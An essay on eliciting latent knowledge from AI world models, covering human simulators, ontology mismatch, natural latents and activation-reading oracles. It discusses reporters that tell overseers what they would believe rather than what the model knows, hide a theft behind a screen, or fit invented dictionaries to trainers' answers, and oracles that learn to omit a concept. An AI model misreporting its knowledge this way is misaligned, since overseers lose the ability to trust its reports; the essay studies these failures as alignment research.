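Christiano's notation shows what a human simulator can do without. Let S be the set of histories of the world that a person can conceive of, P the probability the person gives to each, and O(s) what the camera would show in history s. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′. The two models share only the observations, written ω. The function Answer gives the answer to a question q for any set of probabilities over the histories in S. A person who reasons perfectly from the video gives

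HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The answer we want instead is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here the AI first works out, in its own terms, what is probably happening. The correspondence c then turns each of the AI's histories into one in human terms, for example by grouping small parts into objects.

Copying human judgement does not require c, because it relies on the video, which both models represent in the same way. Suppose a person thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the diamond stays put and a 0.01 per cent chance that a thief replaces it with a screen showing a perfect picture of it. In every other case, the camera would show an empty pedestal. If the video shows the diamond, the person should be 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001), or about 99.99 per cent, sure that it is there. A human simulator would output the same confidence even if the predictor's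 state represented the screen in full detail.

The detour through the video also maps the AI's histories to human ones, but it maps a perfect screen to "the diamond is safe" and a screen that has slipped by a centimetre to "someone has stolen the diamond". A good translation should not jump like that between two nearly identical situations. We could try to penalise such jumps, but we would need to know which of the AI's states are nearly identical, and it is hard to see how we could learn that without already having c.

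In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why to expect them to exist. Their rough idea is that the AI's model and the human's both predict well because both correspond to reality, so one could translate from the AI's model to reality, and from reality to the human's. This is much like Scheffler's reply to Kuhn, that people with different theories can still be talking about the same thing.

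Translating through reality works for the diamond, but it does not always give a single translation. The old word "heavier", applied to the two objects on the Moon and on Earth, can be translated in two ways. A correspondence based on mass produces a human history in which the object on the Moon is heavier, and one based on weight produces a history in which it isn't. Both quantities are real, so reality does not determine which correspondence to use.

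Field's rule still applies if we treat each acceptable correspondence as a candidate. But a reporter trained to find *the* correspondence would simply pick one, and nobody would see that it had made a choice. For an abandoned term such as "phlogiston" there may be no acceptable correspondence at all. (Research on natural latents, hidden variables that each part of the data reveals by itself, looks for conditions under which a translation must exist.)

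### Narrow elicitation and its border cases

Christiano and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by limiting themselves to what they call narrow elicitation. They want correct answers only to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood the situation. This is a sensible place to start, because a reporter that hides an obvious theft has failed whatever we decide about harder cases.

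*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also suggests that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to think, people can leave the difficult questions to their wiser future selves. If it becomes unclear whether anyone is still alive, something has already gone wrong, so a cautious planner could keep to plans for which the answer is a clear "yes". This is persuasive for "alive", but less so for a word like "deceive", because a system that deals with customers every day could hardly avoid borderline cases.

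Some borderline cases resemble the fates of old scientific terms. In one, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The answer should be "yes", because the AI's description only refines what "chair" means.

If someone has replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, whether it is "the same chair" depends on whether we mean a continuing arrangement of parts or the original wood. Similarly, if a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years, whether the owner still has the same diamond depends on whether we mean the crystal or the original atoms, which diamond owners have never had to decide.

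If an AI built a copy of a strawberry from scratch, it would also be unclear whether the word "strawberry" applied to it. A causal theorist who thinks the word covers everything with the same inner make-up as ordinary strawberries would accept the copy as a strawberry. Biologists would have a reason to reject it, because they classify living things by descent.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that in such cases we ask why the thing looks the way it does, instead of whether the word applies. The chair normally looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 because nothing much has happened to it. If someone has replaced its parts, that explanation is false whichever sense of "same" we choose. Similarly, we can ask whether the strawberry grew on a plant, whether that plant came from another plant, and so on, back to one that was there before the AI did anything unusual. The reporter can reply that the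 atoms came together by chance, or that something happened that the asker can't understand, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation. It doesn't have to explain how the AI built the fruit.

This is a good way to handle split terms because it replaces an indeterminate question with one that has the same answer on each reading, and the person asking does not need to know the readings. It works less well as a test of whether anything is wrong. In their version of the story, a strawberry plant grows from a seed, but commercial growers propagate most of their strawberries from runners. A reporter that applied this story literally would flag most of the strawberries in the shops, so someone has to decide which departures from the usual story matter.

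Christiano and colleagues' example of tiny machines in a person's brain raises the same issue. If Alice asks Bob for a random number and the machines make him say "seven", they would accept "it was random" as an explanation. If she asks for the capital of France and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that would have recalled "Paris", it would be wrong to say he answered from what he learned at school. Alice doesn't know how memory works in either case, but she thinks something in Bob's brain stores what he learned, and in the second case that is false.

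The machines could still bias thousands of "random" events towards some goal, even if each event is unremarkable on its own. Christiano answers that events we cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences we can understand. An AI that arranged such a bias must have been tracking those consequences, so we could ask about them instead.

### Miasma

Asking for causes works badly for the last border case, an abandoned term. Suppose an AI attributes flu to viruses, while its overseers attribute it to miasma, the bad air that many doctors blamed for epidemics well into the nineteenth century. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such a cluster. Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, but if a poisoner had used the guest list to poison all ten, the reporter should not blame miasma. Christiano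 and colleagues would never count a failure in such a case against a method, however, because deciding the right answer would be a philosophical problem rather than one in machine learning.

On their suggestion, "miasma" names whatever usually causes such clusters of illness. This is the causal theory of reference, which had the awkward result that "phlogiston" named oxygen. But if "miasma" means a poisonous vapour from rotting matter, there was none at the party, and the answer "yes" is not true.

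With flu, the generous reading does little harm. Overseers who hear that there is miasma in the room will open the windows, which helps because flu spreads through the air. But many doctors also blamed miasma for cholera, and in 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump in Broad Street. If someone had asked a reporter whether there was miasma in Broad Street, the same rule would have given "yes", and the residents might have aired their rooms and kept drinking the water. So "miasma" is a split term on the causal reading, because it stands for different things in different epidemics, and an abandoned term on the descriptive reading.

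Asking for the causal history doesn't help, because the method compares what happened with what the asker believes normally happens. People have roughly true beliefs about where chairs and strawberries come from. But the overseers believe miasma normally causes flu, which is false even when nothing unusual has happened. A strict reporter would reject the miasma explanation for every outbreak, and a lenient one would have to decide how false an explanation can be before it counts as wrong. Christiano and colleagues are right that this is a philosophical problem, but trainers settle it, intentionally or not, when they mark a reporter's answers about miasma right or wrong.

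### Truth under some interpretation is cheap

Suppose we could guarantee that training never produced a human simulator. Every reporter would then contain a dictionary that links human words to parts of the predictor, and would answer "yes" only when "yes" was true under that dictionary. From a logician's point of view, this guarantee would help very little, because training favours any dictionary that makes the trainers' answers true. There are many of these, and only one may be what the trainers meant.

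Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation. So if the trainers never contradict themselves, some interpretation of their words makes everything they say true. That interpretation might link "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs and change the meanings of the other words to fit.

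Even without such scrambling, the trainers' answers fit many interpretations of "The diamond is in the vault." If they have labelled all but a hundred of the predictor's states, there are still 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the rest true or false.

More data and a preference for simplicity should rule out silly dictionaries, such as one that maps diamonds to eggs, because few things in the world have exactly the same structure as diamonds in vaults. But a reporter could also make up a new dictionary for each question, by predicting what the trainers would say and then finding an interpretation that makes it true. More answers from the same trainers would never expose it. The reporter would be honest only in the thin sense that its answers were true under its own dictionary, and it would be as useless as a human simulator.

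Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI researchers did. Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell in 1928 that if we know only the structure of the world, we know little more than how many things it contains, because any large enough collection can be arranged to have that structure. Hilary Putnam later used a similar argument against the idea that a true theory must be about one definite set of things. David Lewis replied that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the more natural ones when usage doesn't settle which property is meant. Engineers make a similar assumption when they prefer simple mappings between an AI's concepts and ours. This is reasonable, but the intended mapping for a very large predictor might not be simple.

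*ELK Thought Dump* uses the idea of a radical interpreter, a hypothetical being who knows every fact that bears on the meaning of a language but does not yet understand the language. The interpreter could check what people say about the diamond against the diamond itself. The people who train a reporter cannot do this in the cases that matter most, because they don't know what happened.

One proposal is to use evidence about how each of the predictor's concepts arose, which the trainers' answers leave out. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and other people learned it from them. Researchers could similarly trace a network's concepts by examining it at intervals during training. If they know that the next batch of data contains pictures of cats, they can look for a part of the network that begins to respond to cats, label it, and follow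 it as the network changes. They could then train a reporter to do the same.

This approach applies the causal theory of reference to a machine and could decide between dictionaries that fit the finished network equally well. It also inherits the qua problem, since a part that appears during training on cats might respond to cats, to fur or to sofas. The reporter would also learn any systematic mistakes the researchers make.

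The proposal is no help with split terms, for a different reason. We can learn about a network's concepts from its history, but not about ours. Even if we knew exactly when a predictor began to represent mass and weight separately, we would not know which of them people meant by "heavier" in 1600.

A refinement of the proposal deals with this more directly. Suppose that someone in 1763, who cannot tell jadeite from nephrite, keeps a lump of jade in a vault, and the AI plans to turn it from one mineral into the other. The right answer to "Is the jade still in the vault?" seems to be "yes", but that leaves out the most important thing that has happened to the lump. The reporter could check whether the answer stays the same under the various ways people might later refine their vocabulary. If it varies, the reporter would add that something has happened that the asker has no words for. This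 amounts to Field's rule with future meanings as the candidates.

The reporter should not adopt the refined vocabulary. Suppose people use "water" for any clear liquid in a bottle, including the strong spirit they keep in the vault. A thief swaps the spirit for H₂O. If someone asks whether the water is still there, a reporter that uses the word in its modern English sense will truthfully answer "yes", and the owners will think their spirit is safe.

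### Automated ontology identification

A more ambitious hope is that a machine could find the right translation by itself from a limited set of easy examples. An argument against this starts from a definition of automated ontology identification as a method that must be safe and must generalise. The method is safe if the reporter it finds never answers "yes" when the right answer is "no", though the reporter may wrongly answer "no". It generalises if the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

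If such a method exists, we could add the newly settled cases to the easy set, train another predictor, find another reporter, and repeat. Each reporter is safe, so it is also safe to answer "yes" whenever any of them does. If we can always find a predictor that has learned something useful for the next step, the process can stop only when every case has the right answer. A few easy questions about diamonds would then be enough to determine what counts as a diamond in every possible situation.

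It seems doubtful that a machine could learn from easy examples how to extend human concepts to harder cases, because people often extend their concepts according to what they care about. For instance, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. When an experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, how they classified the pilot depended on why they were drawing the distinction. The easy examples contain only plain facts, so it is hard to see how a machine could learn such purposes from them. It might avoid the problem by stopping before such cases, but knowing where to stop also seems to depend on our purposes.

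Nobody has turned this argument into a proof, and parts of it look weak. An endless series of improvements need not cover everything. For example, a program that sorts essays by topic could improve forever by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay each time. Small risks of error also add up. If each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of making no mistakes in a hundred steps would be about 37 per cent.

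A better objection is that no method can extract information that the easy examples don't contain. Suppose a word has two possible meanings that agree about every easy case and disagree about a new one. A safe method cannot answer "yes" to the new case, because that would be wrong under one of the meanings, so it stops there. The method has to detect that both meanings are possible, but it doesn't have to determine which would serve our purposes better.

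This would be a very good result, because the machine would stop where our words stop being determinate. But someone has to specify which meanings count as possible. If we allow every meaning that logic permits, some gerrymandered meaning will exclude each new case, and the method will never generalise. If we allow only sensible meanings, we need a rule for what is sensible, and we can't get one from the easy examples. Supervaluation had the same problem with its list of candidates.

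The translation rule may well have to mention our purposes. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule. The dog's organs would still work together, but it could not digest ordinary food and would starve. Is the dog healthy just after the operation? Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference, because its crystal structure is its own mirror image. We would want a warning about the dog and not about the diamond, yet a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would have no reason to include examples that showed the difference. That person could still ask, "Will the dog be able to live on the food we have?", which has a plain answer.

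### Work since 2021

Recent work has made the contrast between the two reporters more exact, but some of it sets the problem of mismatched concepts aside. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an answer as truthful if it matches the world and honest if it is what the system itself considers most probable. For a question about a variable Y, the answer y is honest if

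Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

for every other possible value ŷ, where the probabilities come from the system's own model.

They replace the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluation process would mark correct. In one of their examples, engineers train a system to classify code as correct or incorrect, using only accurate labels. The system may still learn to predict what an engineer would say, which will matter only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

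Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes during training, and a system can learn to predict those mistakes, then every system that performs as well as possible will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that has no preference among equally capable systems may still produce an evaluation simulator. The result does not rule out avoiding this with methods that favor some equally capable systems over others, for example based on what happens inside them.

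They also assume that the developers and the system share the same variables, and that each question refers to exactly one of them. They acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model. Their definition doesn't cover this case, because there would be no Y to assign a probability to. A different problem arises when one human term matches several of the system's variables. The system may have separate variables for mass and weight and be completely honest about both, but the definition doesn't determine which one "heavier" refers to in a question.

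*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that tells a language model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to good. When people use the model, they ask for answers an ideal evaluator would want. If this works, the model should stop imitating people who are easily fooled. But an ideal evaluator who knew about relativity would not accept "yes" or "no" to the question about the flares, and one who answered in a refined vocabulary could mislead the asker about the bottle in the vault. So the method depends on whether the imagined evaluator uses words the way the asker does.

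Christiano and colleagues started with the approach of training on easy questions in the hope of getting good answers to hard ones. This approach is still unreliable. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested it, along with methods that use no human labels, on datasets designed to reproduce three realistic difficulties. Some combinations of the methods did better, but none performed reliably well.

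Researchers have also built systems that look much like reporters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that receives a question in ordinary English and another model's activations, the numbers that the other model computes as it processes a text. The first model's training includes answering yes-or-no classification questions, predicting the text just before or after the activations, and answering questions about the other model's instructions. In a related method called LatentQA, a separate language model writes the training questions and answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI, lists as an unsolved problem how to tell whether models that read activations explain what the activations represent or take shortcuts. A model that guesses a likely answer from the question's wording would be taking a shortcut, much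 like a human simulator.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that even a familiar concept can be lost in translating a model's activations into words. They trained language models to play a game in which each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained activation oracles on these models and asked the oracles for the secret words.

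Oracles were especially bad at naming the secret word when they had been trained on a model with the same secret. For models trained only on this game, these oracles named the exact word 35 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 94 per cent for an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret. When close associations also counted as correct, the figures were 51, 86 and 99 per cent. Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to report it. Those oracles had apparently learned to leave out something that was always present during their training. The people and models involved all have the word "leaf", so the failure did not come from a mismatch of concepts. An overseer who gets no answer from such an oracle therefore cannot conclude that nothing inside the model matches the human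 word.

A newer method trains without human answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, researchers score the pair on how close the reconstruction is to the original, and the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve. Scoring by reconstruction removes one reason to imitate a human judge and ties each description to the model's internal state, unlike a dictionary made up to suit the trainers.

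But good reconstruction does not guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings. If the first model swapped "left" and "right" in all its descriptions, and the second swapped them back, the score would be the same. A complete swap is unlikely because both models learned ordinary English before this training, but the score alone would not reveal a smaller drift in meaning.

Such a drift is also hard to catch by reading the descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that says a recipe is about dogs. The description probably doesn't accurately describe what the model was computing, but the paper doesn't call it false, because the concept of dogs could still have played some part.

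## When translation between two world models is guaranteed

The correspondence c was supposed to translate an AI's world model into a human one, but the Alignment Research Center could not explain why we should expect it to exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that a translation must exist for some concepts, almost regardless of which concepts the AI uses.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who make the same predictions but may explain them differently, and ask which concepts one agent can be certain of finding, in some form, in the other's model. Quine argued that two models can agree on everything anyone could test and still have quite different inner structures. In practice, though, people seem to share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must rule out most of the possible meanings before they hear the word.

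### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent, is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its data. Suppose a gas in a closed container has settled to an even temperature, and we record how the molecules are moving in two chunks of it that are some distance apart. Call the records X₁ and X₂. If the molecules in one chunk are moving fast, those in the other probably are too. The latent that explains this is temperature, which is the same in both chunks.

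Once we know the temperature, the first record tells us nothing more about the second. This is mediation. In symbols, a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

We can also work out the temperature from either chunk alone. This is redundancy, and it requires functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. *A visual guide to natural latents* explains that it captures "all and only" the information that the two observations share. Its example is a collection of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Height and colour are correlated across the collection but not within either species, and we can tell the species from either height or colour alone. If we used the plant's exact height as the latent instead of its species, it would still mediate, but we could not infer it from colour.

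### Why the translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Λ mediates between two observations, X₁ and X₂, and another variable Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact case has a short proof. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent because Λ mediates between them, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary, so Λ′ has just one possible value once we know Λ.

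Let Λ′ be a person's concept, such as temperature, and Λ be whatever the AI uses. The AI might describe the gas by listing the speed of every molecule in the first chunk, with no entry for temperature. That list mediates between the chunks because, once we have it, we can learn nothing more about the second chunk from the first. So the list must determine the temperature, which we can indeed calculate from the average energy of the molecules.

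The same strange AI shows why redundancy is necessary. If the person's concept depended on something that only the second chunk reveals, we could not recover it from a list of speeds in the first. Suppose that the person and the AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each one's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell show that the person's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whatever the AI's latent is, if and only if the person's latent is natural. A concept that isn't natural might still translate into a particular AI's model, but this isn't guaranteed.

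This result is attractive to an overseer because only the human concept has to be natural, and the AI's latent can contain any amount of extra detail. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

### How much error the theorem tolerates

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that most probability distributions have no exact natural latent, including every non-trivial bell-curve distribution. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, one per cent of noise is enough to destroy an exact latent. The theorem would therefore be of little use without a version for approximate natural latents.

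That version measures errors in bits of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. Suppose the AI's latent leaves ε₁ bits of connection between the observations unexplained, and each observation leaves up to ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the person's latent. Then the AI's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about the person's latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually give the same one. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the first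 median to within about 0.12 bits.

Carol knows the first median for certain from the first batch, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero. We can therefore tighten the bound to 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* derives the theorem in a few lines from standard inequalities, so it is easy to see how the errors add up.

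### Weighing things in one place and in several

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss weighing, but we can use their conditions to see what happened to "heavier". Suppose we weigh an object with a mass somewhere between 1 and 100 kilograms twice, on a good spring scale in the same town. We can learn how heavy it is from either reading. Once we know that, the readings differ from it only by small, unrelated errors. Heaviness is therefore very nearly a natural latent over these weighings, and an AI that predicts them as well as we do must have some equivalent of it.

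But the theorem does not determine whether that equivalent is mass or weight. Gravity is the same for every weighing in the town, so weight is a fixed multiple of mass and both are natural.

Next, suppose someone tosses a coin before each weighing to choose between the Earth and the Moon, and records the reading but not the place. A reading of 98 newtons could come from a 10-kilogram object on Earth or a 61-kilogram object on the Moon. Mass still explains the connection between the two readings, but we cannot determine it from either reading alone, so redundancy fails. Weight doesn't work either, because it may have differed between the two weighings. An AI could use the first reading as its latent, and we could not recover the mass from that.

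If each record includes the place, we can divide the reading by the local strength of gravity and get the mass from either record. Mass is now natural. The object's weight at the first weighing is not, since the second record doesn't say where the first weighing happened. (Its weight *on Earth* is natural, but that is only its mass in different units.)

Whether mass or weight is the more natural quantity depends on which observations we add to the original weighings. Mass stays natural when we add some kinds of data, and Lewis's idea that words refer to the more natural properties then seems to support the view that "heavier" meant "more massive" all along. Other data favour weight. Suppose we hang an object from a spring and then from a rubber band, both in the same unknown place, and record how far each one stretches. We can work out the object's weight there from either record, but not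 its mass. I can't see anything in how traders used "heavier" before Newton that would justify adding one kind of data rather than the other.

*A visual guide to natural latents* points out that a latent is natural only relative to a set of data. If someone painted all the tulips blue, we would have to change how we tell them from sunflowers. Users of a word come to mean different things by it when they meet cases unlike the ones they learned it from. The theorem covers those cases only if both agents already agree in their predictions about them.

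### A translation is not yet a meaning

Even within the shared data, we have to connect latents with words. An AI could represent a gas by its coldness, a number that falls as the temperature rises. Coldness and temperature determine each other, so the theorem treats them as equivalent. Someone who assumed the AI's number meant temperature would always get the wrong answer when asking which of two gases was hotter.

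Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still do the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. The theorem also provides no method for finding the function from the AI's latent to the person's, and no guarantee that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time. We know how to average the energies in a gas, but we may not know where to start with a large neural network.

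### When the AI predicts better than people do

The theorem assumes that both agents make identical predictions about the observations in question. They can disagree about anything else. For example, a doctor and an AI that expect the same symptoms in the same patients satisfy the assumption for those symptoms, even if the AI forecasts epidemics much better. But overseers mostly want help in areas where the AI knows more than they do, and the assumption fails there.

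*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee nearly identical latents. In its example, two agents are thinking about a communication channel that receives a million random bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a million billion.

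The two agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, since 50 bits of evidence would convert either agent to the other's view. Yet one agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while the other's is empty because, in its model, the input and output share nothing.

A commenter on the post suggested that this is how things should be, because a single clever experiment can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read about it may reorganise most of their concepts. That seems right as a description of science, but it is a problem for an overseer, who can't infer that an AI shares their concepts from predictions that are close to theirs by this measure.

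As a partial repair, the post constructs each agent's latent by randomly redrawing each part of the data given the rest. In the channel example, the latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. The method works in general, though the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows.

Small errors can also do harm when the predictions match perfectly. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond in the vault. When they show a diamond, there is a 0.01 per cent chance that both are filming a perfect picture on a screen. Either camera alone leaves about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so its presence is very nearly redundant. By the theorem, the AI's latent can then leave at most about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the diamond.

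But an AI whose only latent was "the cameras show a diamond" would stay within that limit. This latent explains why the cameras agree, and the only uncertainty it leaves is about thefts that involve a screen, which are the cases the reporter was meant to handle. The predictor in the original story does represent the screen, but the theorem doesn't imply that it must.

### Fitting one model to another

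De Blanc's 2011 method does not require the two models to make the same predictions. In the corridor example, an agent that starts at the left end reaches the right end after three steps in the old model and four in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem therefore doesn't apply, but de Blanc's method still produces a translation.

That translation is meant to carry over the agent's goal, which is expressed as a function U that assigns a value to each state of the old model. If φ is a map from new states to old ones, the agent can value a new state by translating it and then applying U. De Blanc allows φ to be uncertain, so it maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. A second map, from old states to new ones, is written φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ.

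Each model has a table Tˣ that gives the chances of moving between states when the agent takes action x, and a table A that gives what the agent will see in each state. A good pair of maps should let either model stand in for the other. For instance, we can translate a new state into the old model, take a step to the right there, and translate the result back. This should give the same answer as taking the step in the new model. De Blanc looks for the maps that make the following total as small as possible, where the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models and D measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another:

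Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The program starts with random maps and keeps making small changes that reduce the total until no small change reduces it further. It stopped at different maps on different runs, so it can end with a pair that is not the best.

In the corridor, the agent's goal was to stand at the right end. The translated goal gives the new right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, which is clearly what we would want. De Blanc also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the ends but much less true of the middle of the longer corridor. When the new middle cell is translated to the old model and back, it maps to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and to its two neighbours with probabilities of 0.360 and 0.355.

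De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, but scientists often need a new instrument to discover that one term covers more than one kind of thing.

Another problem for questions is that the method always returns a translation, even when the old words don't determine one. An agent that wanted to stand in the old second cell could reasonably value the new middle cell at about one half, but an overseer couldn't learn from that figure whether the agent was in the second cell.

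The translation also depends on what the agent can sense. Suppose the old model describes objects only by their heaviness, and the new one describes them by mass and location. An agent whose only instrument is a spring scale would get the best fit by matching heaviness with weight, because weight determines what the scale shows. With only a pan balance, it would match heaviness with mass. The people who used the old word had both instruments, so the best match would depend on how much each instrument's readings counted towards the overall fit.

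### Extensions since 2025

Wentworth and Lorell's form of redundancy requires each observation to determine the latent, apart from small errors. A looser form requires only that, given one observation, the other adds no information about the latent. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, either one gives as much information about the temperature as the two together, but neither gives it in degrees. The example still contains a latent that meets the stricter requirement, namely whether the temperature is above the point at which the mirror fogs.

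Researchers can test for loose latents fairly easily, so it would help to know that a strict latent exists whenever a loose one does. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this, but the proof contained a mistake. A year later, Lorell (2026) published a computer-checked proof for pairs of observations in *Redux*. It shows that if the loose latent's errors add up to ε bits, there is a strict latent whose errors add up to at most 1,771 × ε bits.

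With a constant that large, the theorem guarantees little in practice. If a loose latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the theorem guarantees only that a strict latent exists with an error below about 1.8 bits, which is more than the information in a yes-or-no answer. People who responded to the post, with much help from AI systems, reduced the constant to 96, which lowers the limit in this example to below 0.1 bits. They also extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number, and showed that for two observations the constant cannot be lower than about 1.95.

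A realistic world model has many latents at different levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers such models, and *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of his result. Its example is 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, which fall into two groups. A good model has a latent for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. Eisenstat scores models on whether they attach each latent to only the points it influences.

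If two models both score perfectly, we can translate between them, but not always one latent at a time. The guarantee covers a latent together with all the latents above it, such as a cluster's centre along with its group's centre and the common shape. This is a little like Kuhn's claim that people learn scientific terms in groups, but it is more optimistic than his view because the groups as a whole can be translated.

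*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the mathematics of short descriptions to study why concepts split and merge, and why different minds arrive at the same ones. Its examples include Greek astronomers, who had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognised them as one object.

Researchers have also looked for guarantees in how networks learn. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that two deep linear networks trained by the usual method end up with the same internal representations up to a rotation, even if they differ in size and learned from different data. Deep linear networks are much simpler than the networks behind current AI systems. Most solutions that would perform equally well do not match in this way, so the agreement comes from the training and not from the task alone. The proof also suggests at least six ways the agreement can fail.

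## How far the concepts of present AI systems differ from ours

A theorem about natural latents can guarantee that two idealised agents share a concept, but we need experiments to find out how far the concepts of real AI systems match ours. The results are easy to misread because a mismatch can take several forms, most of which don't change what a question means.

A system may encode a human concept differently, for example by recording coldness instead of temperature, and then the overseer needs a decoder. It may lack the concept, as a black-and-white camera lacks colour, and then it cannot answer the question, although the question still has an answer. It may have an extra concept, as when an AI models bacteria and its user knows only about being sick, and then it has information the user lacks. The truth conditions of a question are in doubt only if the system has a different concept in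 place of the human one, so that the human word could refer to more than one of the system's categories, as "heavier" could refer to mass or weight.

### Do separately trained models represent things alike?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its representation of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. If this is right and human concepts fit the same model of reality, an overseer could expect a capable system to represent most of our concepts in some form.

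One way to test the hypothesis is to give a vision model a set of images, give a language model their captions, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The more neighbours the two lists share, the more alike the models are. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models were more similar to vision models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons that have nothing to do with shared concepts. Models that represent each item with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance on measures that compare all the items at once. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper models are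 more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the choice of the best layers. Let τ be a score that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an observed score s then becomes

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

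If τ is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. It reduced the correlation between the language model's capability and a common measure that compares all the items at once from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models also matched much more closely on which items were neighbours than on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near which.

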